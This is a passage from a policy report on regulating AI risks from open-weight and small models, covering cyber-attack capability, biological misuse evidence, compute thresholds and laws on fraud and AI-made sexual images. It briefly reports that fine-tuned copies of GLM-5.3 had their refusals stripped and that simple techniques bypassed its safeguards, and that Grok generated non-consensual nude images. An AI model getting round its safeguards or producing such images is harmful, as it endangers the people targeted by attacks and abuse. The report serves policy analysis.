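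More efficient training also helps followers, though a few months of progress would save only part of the cost. Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, and the compute needed for it falls by half to two-thirds a year, two of the illustrative rates used earlier. After seven months, a developer would need:

10^26 × (1/2)^(7/12) ≈ 6.7 × 10^25 operations

10^26 × (1/3)^(7/12) ≈ 5.3 × 10^25 operations

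In either case the new model would fall below the threshold in California, New York and Illinois but stay well above the EU's. Distillation could reduce the compute further.

Models also become cheaper to run. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a full-length attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help only if DeepSeek sometimes got past the steps where it usually failed.

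None of this means that the leading open-weight models are small, but even a sparse model the size of GLM-5.2, with its 744 billion parameters, could fall below the EU's compute threshold. If it used 40 billion parameters for each token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, both invented figures, its training compute would be:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP

### What tests of smaller models leave out

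Some security specialists doubt that only restricted models can find security flaws. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that, without using Mythos, researchers can already find many of the flaws it finds. The security firm Aisle claims that its AI system outperforms Mythos in several tests. But Aisle sells that system, and a product built by specialists does not show what a small model could do without their help.

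According to the headline of SecureWorld's *Alert*, GLM-5.2 "just matched Mythos on bug-finding". That would be compatible with GLM-5.2's much weaker result on the simulated network attack, because attacking a network independently also requires a model to move from one computer to the next and follow a long plan.

Anthropic's research came closest to testing a smaller model when a researcher gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a reduced version of GLM-5.3, public information about two known flaws. The model combined them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of the researcher's time and eight hours of the model's, and cost $20.40. Because the researcher had supplied the flaws, the experiment did not test whether the model could search a whole code base and decide which of its millions of lines to examine. The full-size GLM-5.3 came closer to doing this when it found unknown flaws in a web browser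 over a day, with less than an hour of human attention.

Standard tests can have the same gap. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which Axios describes as a test of finding known flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) argues that CyberGym does not measure the ability to discover new ones. It cites the CyberGym paper, in which AI systems caused 759 program crashes. People examined these by hand and confirmed nine previously unknown flaws, about one for every 84 crashes. A small model that reports many possible flaws might therefore be useless to an attacker who cannot tell which are real, and it would create a lot of work for a defender.

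A fair comparison would give Mythos Preview and a small open-weight model the same complete code base, with no hints, and count the real flaws and false alarms each model reports. It would also record the human work and computing costs.

### From April to an open-weight release

Based on the measured lag, open-weight models would take roughly four to seven months to match an ability that appears in a restricted model on 7 April 2026. At that rate, anyone could download a comparable model between 7 August and 7 November.

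For exploit-building, this forecast was about right. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released the weights two weeks later, a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But matching Mythos Preview on one test does not mean GLM-5.3 has reached the current frontier. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate, non-identical test.

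Suppose a defender with access to Mythos Preview finds a serious flaw on 1 June, and the software's maker releases a patch on 1 July. A bank that installs the patch the next day is protected well before GLM-5.3's weights are released at the end of August. A factory that updates its machines once a quarter, and next on 1 October, is still exposed at that point.

The factory may be in danger from July, because attackers can learn of the flaw from the published patch. The experiment with GLM-5.3-Flash suggests that turning such information into an exploit can take only hours. A lag of several months therefore gives defenders time to find unknown flaws, but they have much less time to install a patch once it is public.

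The NCSC therefore advises organisations to install security updates within hours, remove unnecessary connections to the internet, and monitor continuously for intruders. It also tells them to protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups, and replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they cannot update or monitor. SecureWorld quotes a specialist who expects cheap AI attacks to do most harm to devices such as networked cameras and building controls. Owners rarely update these devices, so extra months to install fixes would do little to protect them.

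The same calculation for Astra, starting from early September, gives a date between early January and early April 2027. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC expects open-weight models with comparable hacking ability during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months.

### Buying time for defence

Rules for frontier models could make this head start more reliable. They can require developers to test for hacking ability before release, protect the weights, and give defenders access before the public gets it. AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed models. Theft of Mythos Preview's weights would end that period immediately, so the duties to protect weights in the AI Act and SB 53 are useful even without rules for smaller models.

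Restricted access also leaves out many defenders. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. AISI acknowledges that open-weight models let an organisation work privately and adapt a model to its needs. A small hospital with its own copy could check its systems without sending sensitive data to an AI company. It would still need staff to interpret the results and fix the flaws.

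Attackers benefit from the same privacy. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals could use private AI agents at many stages of an attack, and that this matters more than exceptional skill at any one stage. His argument helps explain why a downloadable model could do more damage than a stronger closed one. But stronger models can find flaws and solve problems that weaker ones cannot, so restricting them is still useful.

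The main objection to relying on this delay is that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious requests and added systems to screen them, but within days of the release several developers had published modified versions. When Anthropic made its own modified version, the refusal rate fell from above 90 per cent to about 2 or 3 per cent on two of three tests, while the model's general scientific ability stayed broadly similar. Fasano and colleagues also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, but failed against safeguarded Claude models.

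Neither a withdrawal order from the European Commission nor an emergency order under the proposed FRONTIER Act would stop people with no connection to the developer from using copies of a model they had already downloaded. These powers can prevent a dangerous release only if officials learn about the model's abilities beforehand and have authority over its developer. Americans and Europeans can download a model from a Chinese company that has no staff in the United States or Europe.

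Anthropic wants governments to test sufficiently capable models independently, including successors to GLM-5.3. For open-weight models, such testing should happen before the weights become public. Z.ai's two-week delay shows that a developer can recognise a dangerous ability in time to hold back a model, but defenders may need months. A longer delay would help them if they had access to the model during that time and no other developer released an equally capable one.

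## Biological risk: chatbots and specialised biology models

AI could contribute to a biological attack in two main ways. A general chatbot could help a novice make a known pathogen, or a specialised model trained on genetic or protein data could help an expert design a new one. "AI bio is not one thing," the researcher David Manheim says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Specialised models need far less training compute than leading chatbots. Newsom's point about small specialised models in his veto of SB 1047 therefore applies more strongly to biology than to most other fields.

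### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence about novices comes from a randomised trial in a real laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use chatbots and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The chatbots were the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial is not known to cause disease.

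The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with chatbots did (5.2 per cent), as did five without (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with chatbots and 55.3 per cent without, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

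Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three central tasks together the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Suppose 1,000 similar people attempted these tasks with only the internet, and 66 succeeded. With chatbots, the number would be:

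66 × 1.32 ≈ 87 people, with a range from about 46 to about 155

The chatbots may therefore have done slight harm, or they may have more than doubled the number of successes.

Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. An analysis of the participants' chats by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, listed by Homeland Security Newswire, also found that the chatbots often gave incorrect advice, and concluded that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. Because bad advice also held participants back, more accurate models could help them more.

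### Why the null result settles little

The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference between the groups at such low success rates. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the chatbot group to complete the central tasks. The actual rate was much lower, which left them only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

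The models are also old. Most participants' work took place before GPT-5 became available in the trial on 7 August 2025, and several generations of models have followed. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, partly because people will become better at using chatbots and may connect them to laboratory software.

In tests on a computer, by contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with chatbots also beat experts with only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The chatbots often scored higher alone than novices did using them. Hindustan Times reports that on one virology troubleshooting test, experts averaged 22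 per cent, novices with chatbots 28 per cent and the latest models alone 55 to 61 per cent.

These scores measure knowledge and reasoning, and the trial suggests that much of this advantage disappears in practical laboratory work. Automation could restore some of it. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 per cent. A novice would still need access to such a laboratory, and its owner could check who was using it and for what.

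Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials and had no need to hide. The trial therefore cannot show how many novices could complete a whole project, with or without AI.

The trial may be more informative about today's open-weight models than about today's frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report* estimated that open-weight models trail the leaders by less than a year. If so, people can now download models about as capable as those in the trial and remove their safeguards. The trial suggests that the help these models give novices is probably modest. But the estimated lag is for general ability, and open-weight models could be further behind or closer in biology.

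### The developers' own thresholds

Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, was among those that companies released with extra safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, according to Anthropic's *System card* (2025). The trial's small effect suggests that Anthropic may have been overcautious about novices, but the interval is wide enough that the precaution may have been justified.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

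The CB-1 classification is a precaution and does not prove that a novice could succeed with the model's help. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that any model has reached this threshold. For CB-2, experts who tested Opus 5.5 found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers after relying on their abstracts, and made errors that people outside the relevant specialism missed. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce human experts.

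The conclusion about new weapons depends heavily on how Anthropic defines CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the definition used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, but now requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, because a model could greatly speed up a team of experts without replacing the best of them. In the June 2026 system card for *Claude Fable 5* and Mythos 5, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 while accepting that, without safeguards, it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold under the earlier definition.

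Outsiders would find such judgments hard to check. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that they depend on labour-intensive tests, which few other organisations would have the resources to repeat.

Smaller chatbots are also reaching the threshold for known weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its mid-sized Claude Sonnet 5 could give only limited help to people otherwise unable to develop such weapons. In October it released its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored about the same as Sonnet 5 or higher on four automated tests. Anthropic treats Haiku 5.5 as having reached CB-1 and uses filters against requests for help with weapons. It did not run the more expensive tests with human participants because the model is not at the frontier, so there is less evidence than for Opus 5.5. Anthropic's summary does not give Haiku 5.5's training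 compute, so it is unclear which legal thresholds the model passes. CB-1 is based on tested capability and can therefore cover models of any size, but it is part of a company's voluntary policy.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also say that their chatbots' alarming answers reflect public information and do not enable real harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). But David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested one chatbot, said it had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". A search engine does not do that, so a chatbot can add risk even if every fact in its answer is public. However, Relman has the expertise to recognise a good answer, which many novices in the trial could not do.

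### Evo 2 and the threshold of 10^23 operations

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report their security and safety tests to the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they used "primarily biological sequence data". Such data are mostly the letters of DNA, RNA or proteins. The biology threshold was a thousand times lower because biology models used much less compute. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, and the AI Act, the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act have no equivalent threshold for biology models.

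Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, shows what difference the lower threshold would make. The model learns to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next fragment of text. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, give it 40.3 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion training tokens. By the usual formula, its training compute was:

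6 × (40.3 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP

This matches their own estimate. It compares with the legal thresholds as follows:

| Threshold | Operations | Evo 2's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order, biological sequence models | 10^23 | 22.5 times the threshold |
| EU guide to what counts as general-purpose | 10^23 | 22.5 times, but Evo 2 does not generate language, images or video |
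| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | 22.5 per cent |
| 2023 US order (general models), SB 1047, California, New York, Illinois, South Korea, FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | 2.25 per cent |

The old order would have covered Evo 2, but the general thresholds for the most powerful models are all far too high to include it. Even a much larger version might fall outside the AI Act, the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, since they apply to general-purpose models. To include Evo 2 by compute alone, the EU would have to lower its systemic-risk threshold by more than three-quarters. The lower threshold would also cover the 30-billion-parameter chatbot from the earlier example, which used 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP and need not have any special ability in biology. A separate threshold for biology models can cover Evo 2 without including such chatbots.

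But a threshold of 10^23 FLOP would still miss some capable models. The smaller version of Evo 2, with 6.5 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens, used about 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the threshold. Evo 1 used 1.26 × 10^22. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, training Evo 1 would have cost about $9,000. A threshold low enough to include it would also apply to many university laboratories.

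The lower threshold leaves out models trained mostly on text, but their training data could still include a great deal of biology. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* points out that a language model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically uses about ten trillion tokens of data, which could include all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences. Such a model might match a smaller one trained only on biological data.

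### Designing genomes with Evo

In April 2025, *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* noted that nobody had synthesised a genome generated by Evo 2 and tested it in living cells. Researchers had mainly used software to compare the generated sequences with natural ones. The same year, *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* described how researchers used earlier versions of Evo to design individual genes that worked.

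By August 2026, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute had moved from designing single genes to designing complete genomes. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that they used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs infected and killed *E. coli*. Evo 1 is well below the order's threshold of 10^23 operations, so a rule based on that threshold would not have covered every model in the project.

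The models proposed the sequences, but experts still had to adapt the models to the task, have the DNA made and test the results in a laboratory. Phages also have small genomes and do not infect people, so success with them does not show that anyone could design a working human virus. Brixi and colleagues found that a stretch of yeast DNA generated by Evo 2, much longer than a phage genome, contained fewer genes than the natural version. The Arc Institute's *Evo 2* adds that the model needs a lot of computing power to run.

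The need for expertise may fall as chatbots learn to do design work themselves or to operate specialised tools for their users. A novice could then benefit from a specialised model without understanding how to use it. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 46 per cent on one test of protein design, compared with 20.2 per cent for Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic. The reduced need for expertise remains a prediction, and Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological weapons project or made a dangerous organism.

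### Controls on data

A developer can reduce a biology model's dangerous abilities by leaving out some of the training data. Brixi and colleagues trained Evo 2 on data that excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, animals and plants. In their tests, the model's predictions about mutations in human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements, and its attempts to produce proteins from these viruses were effectively random.

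Data may therefore be a better guide to danger than compute. The old threshold would have covered Evo 2, which models human viruses poorly. A model specialised in human viruses, with a tenth of Evo 2's parameters and a tenth of its data, would have fallen below the threshold because it would have used a hundredth of the compute, about 2.25 × 10^22 FLOP.

Excluding viral data from training need not make a general biology model much less useful. Viral proteins make up only 2 per cent of one large protein database, according to Epoch AI, and only some of those come from known pathogens. The exclusion would affect vaccine researchers more, since they need models that work well on human viruses.

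The protection is also weak once a model is public. Brixi and colleagues released Evo 2's weights, training code and data, and they acknowledge that further training for a particular task (fine-tuning) could get around the exclusion. If this took 1 per cent of the original compute, a typical share for fine-tuning, it would use about 2.25 × 10^22 FLOP, so a regulator relying on the old threshold would not notice. Governments cannot withdraw virus sequences that are already in public databases, but they could restrict access to new experimental results about the most dangerous viruses. This would make it slower for people outside approved institutions to train specialised models.

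### Screening DNA orders

Turning a digital design into an organism requires physical DNA, which many laboratories order from specialist companies. Screening means that these companies check who the customer is and whether the requested sequence resembles one known to be dangerous. It works the same way for novices and experts, whether they used a frontier chatbot, a small open-weight model or no AI. The novices in the trial did not face screening because the laboratory supplied their materials.

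New US rules on ordering synthetic DNA have drawn "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to a *Science* headline and summary listed by Homeland Security Newswire. Rules in one country leave customers free to order from suppliers elsewhere that screen less carefully. Screening is also likely to work better against copies of known pathogens than against new AI-designed sequences, which may differ enough from natural ones to pass a check based on similarity. Better software could narrow this gap. The start-up Radical Numerics says its AI model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens, but the claim needs independent testing.

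### Access for vetted users

Developers can also restrict dangerous abilities to users they have vetted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is available to the public and will not perform certain biology tasks. Mythos 5.1 is available only through programmes for trusted users, and its safeguards allow more work in the life sciences. Hindustan Times reports that the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, will work with Google DeepMind on similar access to DeepMind's models.

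Vetting users preserves more of the benefit than a ban would. Brian Hie, one of Evo's developers, told reporters that newer versions can generate proteins that might help fight cancer but could also create new toxins. Vetting would let a cancer researcher at a known hospital keep using such a model while blocking an anonymous user. It would mostly burden small laboratories and scientists in countries where a company does not know how to check users.

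For the public version of a chatbot, protection against misuse depends on the filters, and SFist reports that testers got past some of them with known tricks. Filters and vetting both fail for open-weight models. Anyone can already download Evo 2, so a vetting rule could apply only to its successors, and only if their developers kept the weights private. Most of the biology models in Epoch AI's survey had public weights, and their developers would have to stop publishing them, which would make it harder for other scientists to check and build on their work.

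RAND concludes that no single safeguard is enough and recommends combining restricted access and screening with efforts to detect misuse and deter attackers. Screening is probably the most useful of these measures for small specialised models now, because it does not require regulators to find every copy.

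## Fraud and sexual images made with small models

Making a virus requires DNA and a laboratory, and a supplier can check the order, but sending false invoices or turning a classmate's photograph into a nude requires only a computer. In January 2026 Puri, the RAND researcher, estimated how much computing power several kinds of fraud, blackmail and disinformation would require. Ten chips of a type first sold in 2017 would be enough for every campaign in the study.

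### The computing power a campaign needs

Puri first measured how quickly small models had improved, using a Hugging Face leaderboard that scored more than 5,000 open-weight language models on six tests of skills such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. For a given average score, Puri took the models that had beaten it by each date and recorded the size that a quarter of them fell below. For a score of 35 per cent, that size fell about tenfold in a year, probably the year to spring 2025. The best model on the leaderboard scored only 52 per cent. Puri accepts that developers may train models to pass well-known tests without making them much more useful.

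The second part of the study simulated four campaigns based on past cases, using only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters:

| Past case | Simulated campaign |
|---|---|
| Email fraud against the technology company Ubiquiti, 2015 | 2,500 to 25,000 emails over 15 to 30 days |
| Automated accounts posting about Brexit | 50,000 to 100,000 posts over 15 to 30 days |
| Telephone fraud with cloned voices | A live conversation, with each reply ready in one or two seconds |
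| DeepNude, a program that makes fake nudes | 75,000 to 150,000 images over 50 to 100 days |

Puri ran small text, image and speech models on one of the 2017 chips, Nvidia's V100, and measured how much computation each task took. In the simulation, Puri then varied details such as the length of the emails and the size of the model. Puri widened the resulting range tenfold in both directions to allow for unknown computing needs, such as researching the victims, and for more efficient software.

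Much of the range for each campaign fell within the capacity of a single V100 or of an Apple desktop chip, the M2 Ultra. Ten V100s would cover even the highest estimates, and Puri notes that they cost only thousands of dollars on eBay. The Brexit case shows why so little is enough. The accounts posted about 65,000 tweets in two weeks. If a model with 7 billion parameters wrote them at 100 tokens each, it would use:

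2 × (7 × 10^9) × 65,000 × 100 ≈ 9.1 × 10^16 FLOP

A chip that managed a trillion operations a second, a small fraction of the V100's peak speed, would finish in about 25 hours.

Puri then asked whether governments could stop such campaigns by restricting computing power more tightly, and estimated how much computing power five ordinary uses of AI require. The figure below for the Brexit campaign comes from applying the same formula to Puri's assumptions.

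| Task | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-person call centre | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Screening a day's email at a company of 1,000 people | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Writing the posts for the Brexit campaign | 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of automated driving | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Training a system that recommends advertisements | 10^18 to 10^19 |

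The paper's figures don't support its claim that every ordinary use needs more computing than every campaign, since the Brexit campaign would need more than the call centre or the email screening. But the weaker conclusion holds: a limit low enough to stop the Brexit campaign would also stop the protein research, and a smaller campaign could still fall under it.

These figures are for the computing power needed to run a model, so they are most relevant to controls on chips. Lowering a threshold for training compute would have a similar effect. To include Qwen1.5-7B, one of the small models in the persuasion experiments, the EU would have to cut its systemic-risk threshold to about a sixtieth of the current level. Start-ups and universities would then face new duties, while a fraudster could keep using a model downloaded years ago.

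Puri's simulation estimates how much computing power the campaigns would need, not whether they would succeed. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models this small can carry them out. Some of the evidence does come from small models. In one experiment, people recognised fake faces from a model with under a billion parameters only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the evidence on phishing, or fraudulent messages that pose as genuine ones, comes from Claude 3.5, a closed model from a leading developer. Puri replies that several open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since overtaken it in a public ranking, but a good ranking does not show that a model can write a convincing phishing email.

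The simulation also leaves out some difficult parts of an attack. It assumes that the Ubiquiti fraudsters already had access to company email accounts, and it does not count the work of running the 13,000 accounts in the Brexit campaign. If computing power is this cheap, a criminal is more likely to run short of accounts or ways to collect the money. Email providers, phone companies and banks can restrict access to both without knowing which model the criminal used.

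### How much of the fraud involves AI

The FBI put losses from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as colleagues or suppliers and ask for a payment, at $2.9 billion in 2023. Puri describes generative AI as a key driver, but the total includes scams carried out without AI. Ubiquiti lost more than $46 million this way in 2015, long before chatbots could have helped. The $2.9 billion is therefore an upper limit on AI's contribution to the reported losses that year.

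Private companies have published more striking numbers, but these are weaker evidence. SlashNext, a security firm that sells protection against phishing, reported a 1,265 per cent rise in phishing between October 2022 and September 2023. ChatGPT was released during that period, but the timing does not show how many of the messages a chatbot wrote.

The antivirus company McAfee found that a quarter of the American adults it surveyed had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. An appendix to Puri's paper turns this into a fraud "affecting ~25% of Americans", which is a different claim. Suppose everyone would hear about a scam against any of 50 acquaintances, and scammers choose their victims at random. If 0.6 per cent of people were victims, the share who had been a victim or knew one would be:

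1 − (1 − 0.006)^51 ≈ 26 per cent

The figure of 50 acquaintances is invented, but the survey result could occur even if far fewer than a quarter of people were victims. Respondents may also have been unable to tell whether the voice they heard was artificial.

Sextortion is blackmail with intimate pictures. The FBI and police forces in other countries warned of a global "financial sextortion crisis" in February 2023. Puri attributes the crisis partly to generative models. However, blackmailers also use real pictures that they have tricked victims into sending, so the number of sextortion cases does not measure the number of fakes.

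These figures don't identify the models involved, and Puri notes that reports of such crimes rarely do. They show that the harm is large, but not how much of it a rule for small models would prevent. Better records may not solve this, because although OpenAI has shut down accounts used for cyberattacks, no company monitors a model that a criminal runs on their own computer.

### From DeepNude to Grok

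The link to small models is clearest for sexual images. DeepNude, released in 2019, turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. It was a variant of pix2pix, an image model light enough to run on ordinary hardware. People downloaded it more than 95,000 times in its first week, and copies appeared on other sites after the original code repository closed. Puri reports that clones still circulate and contribute to sextortion.

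Whether a small model can make convincing fakes matters less for sexual images than for fraud. A fake nude can humiliate the person it depicts even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake, whereas a false invoice fails if the clerk recognises it.

However, the episode that prompted the EU to act involved a large company. In early 2026 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, generated naked images of people without their consent, as tv3.lt's *ES uždraudė DI sistemas, kurios be žmonių sutikimo kuria seksualizuotas klastotes* recounts. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarises a Politico report, says the chatbot briefly allowed this on the social network X. One of the images showed Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini.

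xAI trains some of the largest language models in the world, so not all of this harm comes from small developers. But the size of those models does not explain the episode, because DeepNude could already undress a photograph in 2019. Grok added convenience and reach. Users of X did not have to install anything, and they could publish the result where they had made it.

A law with a compute threshold could have covered xAI without restricting the images. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes them, and so does the list of four risks in the EU's code of practice. However, xAI could change what Grok did for every user at once, which nobody could do for the copies of DeepNude.

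### The European ban on systems that make sexual images

In *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), the campaign group AlgorithmWatch argued for a ban on making such images because existing EU law, chiefly the Digital Services Act, mainly addresses their distribution on platforms. The European Parliament and Council agreed, and added the ban to the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The regulation became law in July, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

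The ban covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. Neither definition depends on training compute or company size.

Companies that supply AI systems ("providers" in the Act) break the rule in two situations. In the first, the system's purpose is to make the banned material, as with a "nudification" app that never asks for the consent of the person in the photograph. In the second, the system has another purpose, but people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it "without requiring significant technical modification", and the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent this. A general image generator can therefore stay on the market if its safeguards work.

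The explanatory text in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026) gives examples of suitable safeguards:

- removing sexual images from the training data;
- training the model to refuse such requests;
- filtering what users ask for and what the system produces;
- detecting abuse and letting people report it.

The measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. They must also account for foreseeable attempts to get around them, and the provider must respond when it learns of misuse. The law firm William Fry's guide *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) doubts that a provider could meet this standard merely by forbidding such images in its terms of service.

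The ban applies to people and organisations that use AI systems, whom the Act calls deployers, if they intentionally use a system to make the prohibited material, even if the system itself is lawful. It does not apply if the system produces the material by accident.

The ban does not cover cartoons, medical images made with consent, or edits that leave the degree of nudity unchanged, such as a new background. It also does not cover realistic pictures of partly dressed people whose intimate parts are not visible, unless the pictures show sexually explicit activity. The bikini picture of Busch, which helped to inspire the ban, would therefore probably have been lawful under it. The exception for partly dressed people keeps clothing retailers' virtual fitting rooms legal, but it also allows some pictures intended to degrade someone.

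The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 7 per cent is €1.4 billion, more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on models with systemic risk.

Enforcement started slowly. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites in the EU were still accessible on the first day of the ban, according to UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the national authorities that must enforce the AI Act, and eleven countries had made only temporary appointments. One day is too short to judge the ban, but website operators in countries without a regulator face little risk of penalties yet.

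The European Commission began with the companies that help people find these apps, asking Google, Apple and Meta on 2 December how they keep nudification apps off their services. It made the request under the Digital Services Act, so it is using the older law on distribution to help enforce the new one on tools. Bruna Martins dos Santos of Witness, a human rights organisation, wants the authorities to look at payment services too, which could cut off an app's income even if its operator is anonymous.

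### The Take It Down Act

The United States instead targets the publication of these images. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, subject to certain conditions. It covers real photographs and realistic fakes, and also criminalizes threats to publish them. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule.

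| | EU ban | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Providers and users of AI systems | People who publish the images, and platforms that host them |
| When it applies | When someone supplies a system or uses it to make an image | When someone publishes an image or threatens to |
| Main duty on companies | Build in adequate safeguards | Remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request |
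| Real, unaltered photographs | Not covered | Covered |
| Depends on the model's size | No | No |

The American law applies equally to an image from Grok, from DeepNude or from no AI at all, so nobody has to establish which model made it. But removal can come too late. A girl whose classmates share a fake nude has to find out about it and ask for its removal, and a whole school can see it in the 48 hours allowed for removal. The removal rule also largely doesn't cover copies in private messages. Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that removing content after the harm is done is not enough, according to tv3.lt.

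The removal rule does little against sextortion, because the blackmailer relies on an image that is not yet public. The criminal ban on threats applies, but the police have to identify the blackmailer, who may live in another country. A ban on the tools could make the fake harder to produce, unless the blackmailer already has a tool.

### Reaching a downloaded model

Suppose a company publishes an open-weight image model with safeguards, a programmer removes them and posts the altered version online, and a teenager downloads it to make a fake nude image of a classmate. The European ban treats the company, the programmer and the teenager differently.

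The company's position depends on how hard the safeguards were to remove. If the programmer only had to delete a separate filter from the code, a regulator could argue that this was not a "significant technical modification" and that the safeguards were inadequate. Leaving sexual images out of the training data would be a stronger defence, because the programmer would then have to train the model on new ones. Under the explanatory text, regulators should consider how a company distributes its system, including open-source releases, when deciding what corrections to expect. The company can improve its next version but cannot repair copies that people already have.

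It is also unclear whether the ban covers model weights published on their own. The ban applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as a component that needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. The ban would more clearly cover a company that published weights with ready-to-use software than one that published only the weights. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027, could settle this.

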